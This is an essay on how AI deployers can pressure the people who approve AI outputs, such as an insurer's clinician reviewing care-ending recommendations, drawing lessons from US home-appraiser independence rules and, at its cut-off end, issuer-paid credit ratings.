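# Protecting human AI overseers from pressure by the parties who deploy them

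## How a deployer can influence the person who approves AI outputs

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors what an AI system produces and can step in when it is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, and several US states now require a human reviewer for particular decisions. But noticing an error does little good if the organisation that chose the reviewer and pays her salary wants the output approved.

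Suppose an elderly woman is in a nursing facility, recovering from a broken hip. Her health insurer's software predicted a stay of 16 days, and on day 16 it recommends ending her coverage. A clinician who works for the insurer must approve or reject that recommendation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance programme for older people, told private insurers in the programme that such a prediction cannot by itself justify ending care. Under CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), someone must first reassess the patient, and on appeal the insurer must prove that it decided correctly. The woman's coverage therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the clinician, whose employer pays for every extra day. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey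 in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning.

The insurer here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system and usually employs or hires the person who checks it. The clinician is the overseer, a person whose approval an AI output needs, or who can reject or change it. Her sign-off is the recorded approval that lets the output take effect, here as a notice that coverage will stop. An override is her rejecting the recommendation or moving the date. Pressure is anything an interested party does that puts the overseer at a disadvantage for giving an honest unfavourable answer, whether through lost work, lower pay, targets, short deadlines or discipline.

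### The channels of pressure

A deployer can influence approvals before any review begins by choosing who does the reviewing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act leaves this choice to the deployer, which must assign people with the necessary skills. According to *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which collects the views of industry professionals, the Act does not specify how independent those people must be. For example, an insurer with twenty clinicians can see who approves most often and send that person the contested cases, without asking anyone for a dishonest answer. Letting the party under examination choose its own checker is called client selection. It affects outside firms too. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) warns that firms auditing AI systems may give way to the industry's interests to win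 repeat commissions.

Pay can also influence an overseer, even one whom someone else picked, if she earns more for one answer than for the other. A clinician on a flat salary loses no money by overriding the AI. One who earns a fee per closed file loses a little, because overrides take longer, and one whose bonus depends on her unit's spending may lose a lot. The bond market has a well-known version of this problem called issuer-pays, in which the seller of a bond pays for its credit rating, so the rating agency's income comes from the companies that most want a high rating.

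The deployer also decides what the overseer sees. It can show her the software's answer before she forms her own, tell her what the case is costing, or leave out how often the software has been wrong about similar patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its limits among the things an overseer needs when deciding. A stricter remedy is blind review, in which the reviewer judges the case before learning which answer the interested party wants.

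A deployer can influence an overseer by setting short deadlines, without saying anything. An overseer who must review sixty files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to read the software's summary but probably not enough to telephone the nursing facility. Laux notes that an overseer who lacks time may have to base their judgment entirely on the AI's prediction.

Productivity targets that look neutral can also push overseers toward approval. If an approval takes three minutes and an override takes forty, a target for files closed per hour in practice rewards approvals. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the things that undermine oversight. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a California bill on critical infrastructure whose earlier version would have banned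 performance metrics that may push workers into accepting a model's recommendation, but whose later version dropped the ban.

A deployer can also influence the overseer by making overrides take more work than approvals. Approving an output may take one click, while overriding it takes a written reason, a supervisor's agreement and a call to the treating doctor. Some of this paperwork is useful. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, by a European Commission research team (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving overseers a way to justify their overrides so that others can learn from them. But requiring a form only for overrides discourages them. Asking for a short reason for approvals as well would make the effort more equal.

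Finally, after an overseer refuses to approve an output, a manager can give her worse shifts, mark her down as slow or let her contract lapse, and her colleagues will notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a design principle that throughput metrics should not hurt the careers of overseers who override the AI. Approving an output can also hurt an overseer later. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way workers end up taking the blame when an automated system fails.

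### Pressure, automation bias and lack of skill

An overseer may approve a wrong output because someone pressured her, because she trusted the AI too readily (automation bias), or because she did not know enough to see the mistake. One way to tell these causes apart is to test her on files with known errors under different conditions. If she misses an error even without seeing the AI's answer, she does not know enough to catch it. If she finds it on her own but misses it when she can see the AI's answer, the cause is automation bias. If she finds it in a private test with the AI's answer in view but approves the same error at work, something about the job is stopping her from rejecting it, and pressure is the likely explanation.

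Training helps overseers who lack skill. To reduce automation bias, a deployer can have overseers record their own view before they see the system's output, or practise on cases where the system is known to be wrong. These measures do little for a clinician who already knows the patient should stay in hospital but also knows she will face consequences for saying so.

Pressure from a deployer can be hard to separate from automation bias and from people's tendency to save effort. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* cites psychological research showing that automation bias depends partly on organisational factors, which the deployer controls. A rushed overseer will rely on the machine more, whether or not anyone wants a particular answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

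An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell why reviewers approve biased AI recommendations. They had 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system built to be fair and some with advice from an ordinary one that favoured men and Germans. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. In later interviews, participants generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging the organisation's norms. This is consistent with pressure from employers, but the experiment did not vary pay, targets or job security, and the interviews covered only volunteers. The study is therefore good evidence that human reviewers do not automatically filter out biased recommendations, but much weaker evidence that employer pressure is the reason.

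### Pressure without conscious dishonesty

An overseer under pressure from a deployer often doesn't experience it as a choice between honesty and a bonus. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, with two colleagues, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. Every expert scored the same four case files on two standard risk scales. The researchers led some of them, at random, to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and the rest that the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Lawyers do pick sympathetic experts, but that can't explain the difference here because the sides were assigned at random. Not every expert showed the effect. Those who did were "less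 objective than they thought", as Murrie put it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that the gap was wider on the scale that left more to the scorer's judgment. That matters for a clinician deciding whether someone "still needs" skilled care, which also leaves much to judgment. The paper's own experiment had more mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 mock experts a summary of a child abuse case and told them that the defence, the victim's side or the court had retained them. The final credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, though those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the victim's side. Half of the participants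 used a structured method for comparing rival hypotheses, which made no significant difference. Most participants were students who received a few euros, so the study could show little about how people would act with their careers at stake. Still, its results do not support the idea that telling people to reason carefully will be enough.

### When approving a wrong output pays

For the overseer who does see the error, economists have a simple way to describe the temptation, the same one they use for tax evasion. Let C be what refusing costs her, p the chance that someone catches her if she approves a wrong output, and F the penalty if they do. She gains by approving when

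C > p × F

Suppose overriding the AI costs a clinician the equivalent of $300 in unpaid paperwork and lost bonus. Suppose also that 1% of wrong approvals are caught, with a penalty of $10,000 each. Her expected penalty for a wrong approval is $100, so approving leaves her $200 better off than refusing. The two choices cost her the same when the chance of detection equals the override cost divided by the penalty, which here is 3%. If checks catch 5% of wrong approvals, the expected penalty rises to $500 and refusing becomes cheaper. Cutting the cost of an override to $50 would also make refusing cheaper, without any extra checking.

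A much larger penalty would also work in theory, but a deployer has little reason to look for or punish a mistake that saved it money. The chance of detection (p) and the penalty (F) therefore both tend to be small when the deployer is the only one watching.

Most of the protections that other professions have tried act on C. One is the back-check, in which someone independently repeats a random sample of a checker's work to see whether the checker's reports were true. Another is rotation, which requires a checker, or the checker's firm, to be replaced after a set number of years.

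| Protection | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by someone other than the deployer | Lowers C | An honest answer no longer costs the overseer her next case or contract |
| Pay that does not depend on the answer | Lowers C | Approving and overriding earn the same |
| Blind review | Lowers C | The overseer cannot tell which answer would cost her |
| Back-checks | Raise p | A second person may repeat any file |
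| Rotation | Lowers C, raises p | There is less future business to protect, and a successor will see the old work |
| Protection from retaliation | Lowers C | The deployer cannot freely dismiss or demote someone for an override |

Laux points out that rotating auditors makes it harder for them to become good at examining AI systems, which takes time. Khan describes another California bill that would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This addresses Elish's worry about misplaced blame, but it may also lower F, and so make careless approval more attractive unless the penalty for refusing falls too.

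The condition leaves out conscience, which for many professionals is the strongest reason not to approve something they know to be wrong. It also assumes that the overseer knows the output is wrong. As far as anyone can tell, the forensic experts were not weighing a fee against a risk of exposure, so a higher p might not have changed their scores much. Blind review and outside selection look more promising for that kind of bias, because they remove the sense of working for a side.

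### How researchers detect pressure

Researchers cannot observe pressure directly in a large set of records, so they infer it from patterns. One method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change in a similar group not covered. If the share of suspicious reports falls from 30% to 20% where a new rule applies, and from 28% to 24% where it does not, the rule's estimated effect is a drop of 6 percentage points, which is the 10-point fall in the first group minus the 4-point fall in the second. This estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

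The other sign is bunching, where implausibly many reported values fall exactly at a threshold or just on the convenient side of it. If the legal limit for an emission is 100, honest measurements should be spread fairly smoothly across that limit. Many reports at 98 and 99 with almost none at 101 suggest that someone is adjusting the numbers, but they don't show which reports are false.

### What other professions can and cannot show

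Gatekeepers such as home appraisers, company auditors and credit rating agencies give opinions that others rely on before a deal or product goes ahead. In all three fields, a party with money at stake has often chosen or paid the gatekeeper. Governments have reformed these arrangements on known dates, sometimes for only part of a market, and researchers have measured what followed. The review of AI outputs is too new for there to be much comparable evidence.

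The comparison could fail in a few ways. Many gatekeepers work for outside firms with reputations to protect, whereas the insurer's clinician is an employee whom the patient will never meet, so rules about choosing or rotating firms may not transfer well. Some gatekeepers' opinions are also eventually tested in public, as when a highly rated bond defaults. But if the woman with the broken hip goes home too early and falls, perhaps nobody will trace the fall to the clinician's approval.

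The most important difference may be that AI errors can become very rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that paying reviewers for accuracy alone becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI improves. In the simplest version of its model, the chance that a reviewer catches an AI error equals her effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, and effort costs her e²/2. If she earns R for each correct answer and the AI errs with probability r, her best choice of effort is r × R. For her to catch half of the errors, R must be 50 when the AI is wrong once in a hundred files, and 500 when it is wrong once in a thousand. More elaborate payment rules have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy.

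The proposed solution is to plant errors. If 5% of files contain a deliberate mistake and catching one earns a bonus of 10, the reviewer's best effort is again one half (0.05 × 10), however good the AI becomes. The bonuses cost an average of only 0.25 per file. However, the problem in this model is idle reviewers, and the employer wants correct answers. An insurer that saves money on each early discharge has little reason to plant wrongful discharges among its clinicians' files or to reward the clinicians who catch them, so someone else would have to run the test.

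## Home appraisers and the independence rules of 2009 and 2010

A US home appraiser is in much the same position as the insurer's clinician. The appraiser estimates a house's value so that a mortgage lender knows how much it could recover if the borrower stopped paying, and the people who order the estimate usually want it to be high. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard method. The appraiser records the house's features, finds recent sales of similar houses (the comparables), adjusts each sale price for differences such as an extra bathroom, and decides how much weight to give each adjusted price in the final estimate. For a purchase, the appraiser does this after the buyer and seller have agreed a price, and normally with a copy of their contract.

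### Why a low appraisal endangers a sale

Lenders set the terms of a mortgage largely by the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the house. For most US mortgages, that value must be the lower of the contract price and the appraisal (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura 2015, *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*). Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 and plans to borrow 80% of that, or $320,000. An appraisal of $400,000 or more doesn't affect her plan, but if the appraisal is $380,000, the same loan is 84% of the value. To stay at 80% she can borrow only $304,000, so she needs another $16,000 in cash. Otherwise she must pay for mortgage insurance or a higher interest rate, persuade the seller to accept less, or give up the house.

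Buyers often gain from a low appraisal. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura, 2017) cites research in which a low appraisal raised the chance of a renegotiated, lower price from 8% to 51%. About 32% of sales with a low appraisal fell through, compared with 25% of all sales. But the seller, the estate agents and the loan officer have little to gain from a lower price, and they lose if the sale falls through.

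In their 2015 paper, Calem and colleagues turn this imbalance into a small model. Let a be the appraiser's honest estimate, v the contract price and r the value the appraiser reports. When a is below v, the appraiser chooses r to minimise

b × (v − r) + d × (r − a)²

The first term is the expected cost of losing the loan, which grows with the shortfall. The second is the cost of extra defaults from overstating the value, which grows with the square of the overstatement. The best choice is to add b/2d to the honest estimate, stopping at the contract price. If b/2d is $10,000 and the contract price is $400,000, an honest estimate of $393,000 becomes $400,000, and an honest estimate of $380,000 becomes $390,000. The model therefore predicts that appraisals will bunch exactly at the contract price and that even appraisals below that price will be too high.

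In a 2017 paper, Calem and colleagues report that about 30% of home appraisals exactly equalled the contract price and fewer than 10% fell below it. Unbiased appraisals would fall below it about half the time.

They partly blame the requirement to use the lower of the price and the appraisal. Even if both are honest but imprecise, the lower one understates the value on average, by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gap between them. They estimate that standard deviation at 4% to 10%, which makes the understatement 1.6% to 4%. So an appraiser who nudges a value upward may partly be correcting for this understatement. But loans with an appraisal exactly at the contract price defaulted more often than similar loans, which suggests the correction isn't harmless.

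Before 2009, lenders could also penalise appraisers for low values by withholding future work. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation*, a study of subprime lending, describes how a loan officer usually chose the appraiser from a list of favourites. Appraisers who hadn't delivered inconvenient values were more likely to stay on the list. The study quotes a book on the subprime market, according to which brokers didn't need to threaten anyone because they simply "picked another appraiser until someone consistently delivered the results they needed". Through this client selection, an appraiser could lose work without ever hearing why.

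### Washington Mutual and the list of "proven" appraisers

In April 2006 Washington Mutual, then the largest savings and loan institution in the US, began ordering appraisals through eAppraiseIT, an appraisal management company. Such companies take orders from lenders and assign them to individual appraisers, and they are supposed to keep a bank's loan staff away from the appraisers. According to the New York Attorney General's *NY Attorney General Sues First American And Its Subsidiary* (2007), the bank complained within weeks that the values were too low, then pressed eAppraiseIT to use only a panel of "Proven Appraisers" that the bank had picked.

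One email in the case described a plan to let appraisers keep their places on the panel based on "how many come in on value". eAppraiseIT's president told executives at its parent company, First American, that "we have agreed to roll over and just do it". Two months later the president wrote that the firm regarded the practice as a violation of federal rules against influencing appraisers. eAppraiseIT was itself under pressure, because Washington Mutual was its biggest client and a bank executive had raised the possibility of more business once "the appraisal issues" were resolved. The firm supplied about 262,000 appraisals to the bank in a year and a half.

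Washington Mutual denied the allegations, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Suit alleges appraisal firm hiked values* that inflated appraisals were contrary to its interests. This argument is less convincing than it would be from a lender that kept all its loans, because Washington Mutual sold many of its loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and turn them into securities. The Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, sued only First American and eAppraiseIT, because federal law barred his office from suing the bank.

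The case reached trial in June 2012. Appraisers testified that their assignments had stopped coming after years of satisfactory work, and that they later learned they had been removed from the list for refusing to provide the values loan officers wanted. An expert witness testified that the firm's appraisals were generally higher than independent benchmarks. That September, First American's successor agreed to pay $7.8 million, as Stendahl (2012) reported in *CoreLogic Pays $8M To End WaMu Appraisal Inflation Suit*. Of this, $4 million was a civil penalty and the rest covered costs, according to the New York Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Secures $7.8 Million Settlement With First American Corporation And Eappraiseit*. The penalty comes to about $400 for each of the roughly 10,000 appraisals, including honest ones, that the firm had done for the bank in New York.

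### The Home Valuation Code of Conduct

The reform came from a separate and much earlier settlement. Cuomo had subpoenaed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the autumn of 2007 (The Washington Times, 2008). On 3 March 2008, both companies signed agreements with his office and their federal regulator. Under Fannie Mae's *Home Value Protection Program and Cooperation Agreement*, Cuomo ended his investigation of the company, and Fannie Mae promised to stop buying ordinary single-family mortgages from lenders that did not adopt a new appraisal code. The code was not a law, but lenders could hardly ignore it, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for about 69% of new mortgages in 2009.

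A revised version took effect on 1 May 2009. FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2008), published by the Federal Housing Finance Agency, prohibited lenders and anyone acting for them from trying to influence an appraisal by:

- withholding or delaying payment, or threatening to
- withholding future work, or demoting or dismissing an appraiser
- promising future work, promotion or higher pay
- making an order, fee, salary or bonus depend on the value reached
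- asking for a particular value, or for estimates or comparables before the report was finished
- telling the appraiser a hoped-for value or loan amount, except by supplying the sales contract
- giving the appraiser or the appraisal company shares or other benefits
- removing an appraiser from an approved list without prompt written notice and evidence of a substantive reason
- ordering a second appraisal or automated valuation without good reason to think the first was flawed, or an established review policy
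- doing anything else that impaired the appraiser's independence

The code also barred people who earned money from loans from choosing the appraiser. Mortgage brokers and estate agents could no longer select one. A lender's loan production staff and anyone paid on commission could neither select an appraiser nor discuss the valuation with one. Lenders had to give borrowers a copy of the appraisal at least three days before closing and re-test a random 10% of the valuations they used.

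That last duty is a weak back-check, because each lender tested the appraisals it had relied on. The draft of March 2008 would have had lenders send the results to regulators and to a new independent institute. The final code required them to report only adverse findings, and only to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The draft would also have barred lenders from using their own employees' appraisals for new mortgages. The final code allowed such appraisals if the employees reported to someone outside sales. The institute was supposed to take confidential complaints from appraisers, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were each to give it $12 million over five years. Nearly three months after the code took effect, the two companies were still finalising a complaint form.

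### What the Dodd-Frank Act kept and added

Congress put the main ideas into law in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis, and the code then lapsed. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rule, which Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Federal Reserve Board's Interim Final Rule on Valuation Independence* summarises. The rule kept the ban on coercing appraisers and prohibited appraisers and management companies from having a financial interest in the property or the loan. It also barred lenders from making a loan if they already knew of coercion or a conflict of interest, unless they determined that the value was not materially misstated.

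The Act extended these protections from loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to home lending generally. It also requires lenders and their agents to pay independent appraisers a "customary and reasonable" fee, and sets a penalty of up to $10,000 a day for a first violation of the independence rules (U.S. Code, 2010). The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, states in its commentary that the ban also applies to pressure for a value below some amount. Yet appraisers still received the sales contract, which contained the exact figure everyone else in the deal wanted.

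### How much the code changed

Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, tested the code's effects with a difference-in-differences design. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot buy loans above a size limit, which was $417,000 in most of the country, so the code did not apply to larger loans. The appraisal records did not show loan sizes, so Ding and Nakamura divided homes by price at 1.25 times the loan limit, assuming that buyers put down 20%. They left out the cheapest homes to keep the groups similar. For loan denials, they used a second set of records that showed actual loan amounts.

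The study compared October 2008 to March 2009 with June to November 2009, skipping the two months around the start of the code. Unlike the data in earlier studies, its data included applications that lenders turned down. A low appraisal often prevents a loan, so a study of completed loans misses many low appraisals.

| Outcome | Change below the limit (points) | Change above the limit (points) | Simple difference | Estimated effect after controls |
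|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal below contract price | +4.20 | +2.73 | +1.47 | +2.1 |
| Appraisal at least 5% below | +1.72 | +1.13 | +0.59 | +1.2 |
| Appraisal 5% or more above | −4.32 | −3.74 | −0.58 | −1.2 |
| Loan denied for insufficient collateral | −0.51 | −1.48 | +0.97 | +1.2 |
| Loan denied for any reason | −4.86 | −7.21 | +2.35 | +3.3 |

The estimates in the last column allow for differences between cities, lenders and neighbourhoods, and are far smaller than the raw changes in the market. Across all the appraisals in the data, the share below the contract price rose from 9.1% to 15.0%, and the share at least 5% above it fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. But high appraisals also became less common among expensive homes, so the estimated effect of the code on them is only 1.2 points, which is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. The independence rules made inflated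 values somewhat less common, but Ding and Nakamura found that valuations were still too high on average.

The true effect may well be larger than 2.1 points, because the code also covered most of the comparison group, which would hide much of its effect. Many buyers of expensive homes make a big down payment and take a loan under the limit. Ding and Nakamura estimated that only about 23% of mortgage-financed purchases in their comparison price range used a loan above the limit. When they used only more expensive homes for comparison, the estimate rose to 2.7 points and then to 3.3. It was 4.7 points in the four states that the housing crash hit hardest.

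The effect on low appraisals also shrank, from 3.0 points over three months to 1.9 over twelve. Lenders were turning down fewer applicants in both groups by late 2009, so "1.2 points more denials" means that denials for insufficient collateral fell less among loans under the code than they otherwise would have. Over twelve months, the estimate was only 0.5 points.

### Were the low appraisals wrong?

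Estate agents and builders had reason to dislike the code, since it took effect during a housing crash. A federal bank regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had raised concerns about its economic consequences in *OTS Submits Comment Letter on Home Valuation Code and Agreements* (2008). FHFA replied in *Strengthening Appraiser Independence and Improving the Valuation Process* (2009), denying that the code led to lower appraisals and pointing out that prices had started falling long before it took effect.

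Both sides were partly right. Ding and Nakamura estimated that low appraisals became about 2.8 percentage points more common for reasons unrelated to the code. These presumably included the falling market, in which nearby foreclosed homes were selling cheaply and appraisers had few ordinary sales to compare. But the code added another 2.1 points, so FHFA was wrong to say it had no effect.

It is harder to tell whether those extra low appraisals were mistakes, because nobody observed the homes' true values. If unbiased appraisals would fall below the contract price about half the time, 15% still looks like too few. But an appraiser who is nervous or doesn't know the neighbourhood can undervalue a house, and a buyer who loses a mortgage over it is harmed. Ding and Nakamura thought the code may have deepened the fall in prices by making homes harder to finance.

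Refinancing gives some evidence that appraised values became more accurate. A homeowner who refinances replaces one mortgage with another, so there is no sale and no contract price. Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, compared refinancing loans backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac with other refinancing loans. They measured inflation by comparing the new appraisal with the price from an earlier sale of the same house, adjusted for local price changes. Inflation fell more among loans under the code, and those made after May 2009 had lower default rates than loans outside it. Lending standards were changing quickly in those years and may not have changed equally for the two groups, so the code may not explain all of the difference in default rates. The inflation measure is less affected by this problem.

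*Competition and Appraisal Inflation* cites another study, by Sumit Agarwal, Brent Ambrose and Vincent Yao, which also looked at refinancing and found that the code cut appraisal bias by as much as 45%. One possible reason for the larger effect is that the ban on supplying a target value was more effective in refinancing. In a purchase, the appraiser could still read the target in the sales contract.

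### The same house appraised twice

Eriksen and colleagues tested how much that contract matters. When Fannie Mae takes over a house after a foreclosure, it hires a local appraiser to help it decide on an asking price. Once a buyer agrees to a price and applies for a mortgage, the lender orders another appraisal, and this second appraiser sees the contract. They studied 8,533 homes that had both appraisals within six months, between 2012 and 2015, with no repairs or alterations in between. The independence rules were in force by then, and they covered the second appraisal because a lender had ordered it for a mortgage.

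The appraisal by the person who knew the price averaged 5.7% higher, or 4.2% after adjusting for a small rise in local house prices between the two appraisals. On a $160,000 house, roughly the average in the sample, the 4.2% gap is about $6,700. Adjusting also for differences in how the two appraisers described the house narrowed the gap to 3.1%. That adjustment may understate the effect of knowing the price, because a flattering description is one way to reach a higher value. Informed appraisers did tend to rate the same unaltered house slightly higher for quality and condition, although most of the disagreement between appraisers on these scores was not consistently in one direction.

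The extra value built up during the appraisal. The table shows the share of homes valued at or above the contract price at each stage.

| Stage | Appraiser did not know the price | Appraiser knew the price |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the comparables | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | 54% | 82% |
| Final appraised value | 45% | 93% |

Both groups started with comparables that had mostly sold for more than the foreclosed house, since such a house is often among the cheapest in its area. Appraisers who did not know the price used more comparables, 6.4 on average against 3.8. They then adjusted the prices downward because the other houses were in better condition, and the results were close to the eventual contract price. Informed appraisers made smaller reductions, so their averages mostly stayed above that price.

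The clearest sign of bias is in how appraisers weighted the comparables. Suppose the contract price is $400,000 and the three adjusted comparables are $390,000, $396,000 and $408,000. Their plain average is $398,000, which is below the contract price. If the appraiser gives the most expensive one 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the appraised value becomes $402,000. Appraisers who knew the contract price shifted the weights upward in nearly every case where the plain average fell short of it, and rarely did so when the average was already high enough. Appraisers who did not know the price showed no such difference. Of the informed appraisals, 19.2% matched the contract price exactly, compared with 3.0% of the others.

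The appraisers who knew the contract price mostly moved their estimates up toward it. Some movement toward the price is reasonable, because what a real buyer has agreed to pay is good evidence of what a house is worth. But an appraiser who used the price only as evidence would move down toward it about as readily as up.

The comparison isolates the effect of knowing the price less cleanly than an experiment would, because the two appraisers also had different clients and only the second had to worry about spoiling a sale. The 4.2% therefore combines the influence of knowing the price with the wish to please a lender. Foreclosed homes are also unusual, although the researchers found a similar pattern in 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals, of which 92.4% came in at or above the contract price. This is still strong evidence for blind review, and it is relevant to any overseer who sees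 the wanted answer first. Legal independence did not stop appraisers from reaching the contract price. Eriksen and colleagues proposed withholding that price from appraisers, treating high and low comparables equally, defining a home's condition more clearly, and letting appraisers report a range instead of a single value.

### The slide back after 2009

Eriksen and colleagues also studied 17 million home purchase loans that Fannie Mae backed between 1992 and 2015. Just before the crash, over 98% of appraisals were at or above the sale price. The share fell to about 94% in 2009 but was back at 96% by 2015, close to its average before the reforms.

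These figures look milder than Ding and Nakamura's because they cover only completed loans and use the final sale price. Sales that ended because of a low appraisal are missing from the data, and sales where the seller cut the price to match the appraisal count as matches. The trend is still informative, but part of the rebound may come from the recovering housing market. Calem and colleagues (2015) found that appraisers were more likely to report exactly the contract price when house prices were rising, probably because an overstated value seemed less risky. The rise by 2015 therefore suggests that much of the improvement in 2009 came from the crash, and doesn't prove that the rules had stopped working.

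### Management companies, fees and competition

Many lenders responded to the code by handing appraisals to management companies, which made it easy to show that loan staff had not picked the appraiser. In Ding and Nakamura's data, these companies' share of appraisals rose from about 4.5% in the second quarter of 2009 to 47.6% at the end of 2011. Industry estimates of their share before the code were much higher, between 15% and 50%. FHFA pointed out that the code did not favour management companies and that lenders' use of them was already growing. The code's text supports the first point, since it let a lender's own staff choose appraisers if those staff were independent of loan production.

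Appraisal management companies usually paid appraisers less than lenders had, which gave appraisers a reason to spend less time on each house, and some companies sent appraisers who did not know the area. Appraisals that lenders ordered directly were 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points less likely to come in low than those ordered through management companies. That could mean the companies' appraisers were more careless or that they were less afraid of the lender. Calem and colleagues' 2015 paper gives some support to the second explanation, because appraisals through management companies were less likely to match the contract price exactly. Dodd-Frank tried to address low pay by requiring a customary and reasonable fee, but it did not change who chose the company. A lender unhappy with one company could still take its business to another, as Washington Mutual had shown.

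Competition makes that threat stronger. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* examines purchase loans that New Century, a large subprime lender, made between 2003 and 2006. In those loans, 47% of appraisals exactly matched the purchase price and only 2% fell below it. Exact matches were more common in metropolitan areas where appraisers faced more competition. Their share was 3.7 percentage points higher where the number of appraisers per sale was one standard deviation higher, and 1.6 points higher where work was spread more evenly among appraisers by the same margin. The link was stronger where house prices were rising quickly.

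The explanation is that an appraiser with no rivals can report a low value and still get the next job, whereas one among fifty is easy to replace. Competition therefore raises C, the cost of an honest refusal, in the condition for approving a wrong output. But the finding is a correlation within one lender's loans, and the effect disappeared in 2006, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. The economist Konstantinos Tzioumis also found no sign that appraisers who inflated values got more work afterwards. According to the study, however, Tzioumis measured how far appraisals exceeded the price, while a loan officer only cares that they reach it. That seems right, so his result offers little evidence about appraisers who raise a value just enough to save a sale.

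If the competition result holds more widely, making it easier to become an appraiser could lead to more inflated appraisals, even if the newcomers are just as skilled. Rules against threats would not help much, because a lender can switch appraisers without threatening anyone.

### Waivers and automated valuations

By 2026 lenders could often avoid using an appraiser, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's automated underwriting systems could waive the appraisal for some loans. McNamara (2026) reported in September, in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, that the lenders AnnieMac and Lower were relying on waivers and in-house teams to avoid higher fees and delays. The lenders expected a new appraisal reporting standard, compulsory from 2 November, to shrink an already ageing pool of appraisers.

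Lenders can also use an automated valuation model, software that estimates a home's value from sales records and property data. A loan officer cannot pressure the software by withholding future work. In a 2017 paper, Calem and colleagues found that automated estimates predicted defaults better than appraisals did.

The people who choose the software may still prefer high values, and a federal rule addresses this. The Dodd-Frank Act called for quality standards for valuation software, and six federal agencies adopted them in a 2024 rule that took effect on 1 October 2025. The rule applies to lenders and to companies that package mortgages into securities when they use a model to value a borrower's main home, including when they decide whether to waive an appraisal. These firms must have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulation of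 data, "seek to avoid conflicts of interest", test random samples, and comply with anti-discrimination law.

The conflict-of-interest standard is much less specific than the 2009 code. It does not list forbidden acts, and each company writes its own policies for meeting it. A lender could, for example, run several models on the same house and prefer whichever tends to give the highest value, which would be client selection with software in place of appraisers. The 2009 code restricted repeat valuations, including automated ones, and required lenders that ordered more than one to use the most reliable, not the highest. Under the 2025 rule, whether a lender may shop among models depends largely on how strict its own policy is and how closely its regulator reads that policy.

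## Credit rating agencies paid by the sellers of bonds

Bond sellers shopped among credit rating agencies long before lenders could shop among valuation models. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale from AAA down to D, which means the debt is already in default. Bonds rated BBB or better count as investment grade, and the rest as speculative grade, or "junk". Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that ratings spare investors the work of assessing tens of thousands of bonds themselves.

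Many financial rules also depend on ratings. Some funds cannot hold junk bonds, and banks and insurers need more capital (their owners' money, which absorbs losses) if they hold risky ones. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes international bank rules that give government debt a risk weight of zero for the best ratings and 150% for the worst. With a basic capital requirement of 8%, a bank buying $100 million of this debt needs no capital at the best ratings and $12 million at the worst. The seller wants a high rating because it lowers the interest the seller pays, but a buyer who wants a lower capital requirement may want one too.

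### How sellers came to pay

Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974. One explanation Becker and Milbourn cite is that cheap photocopying let subscribers share ratings with others, which made it difficult to charge investors. Under this issuer-pays model, the public reads the ratings for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most deals, or as much as $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

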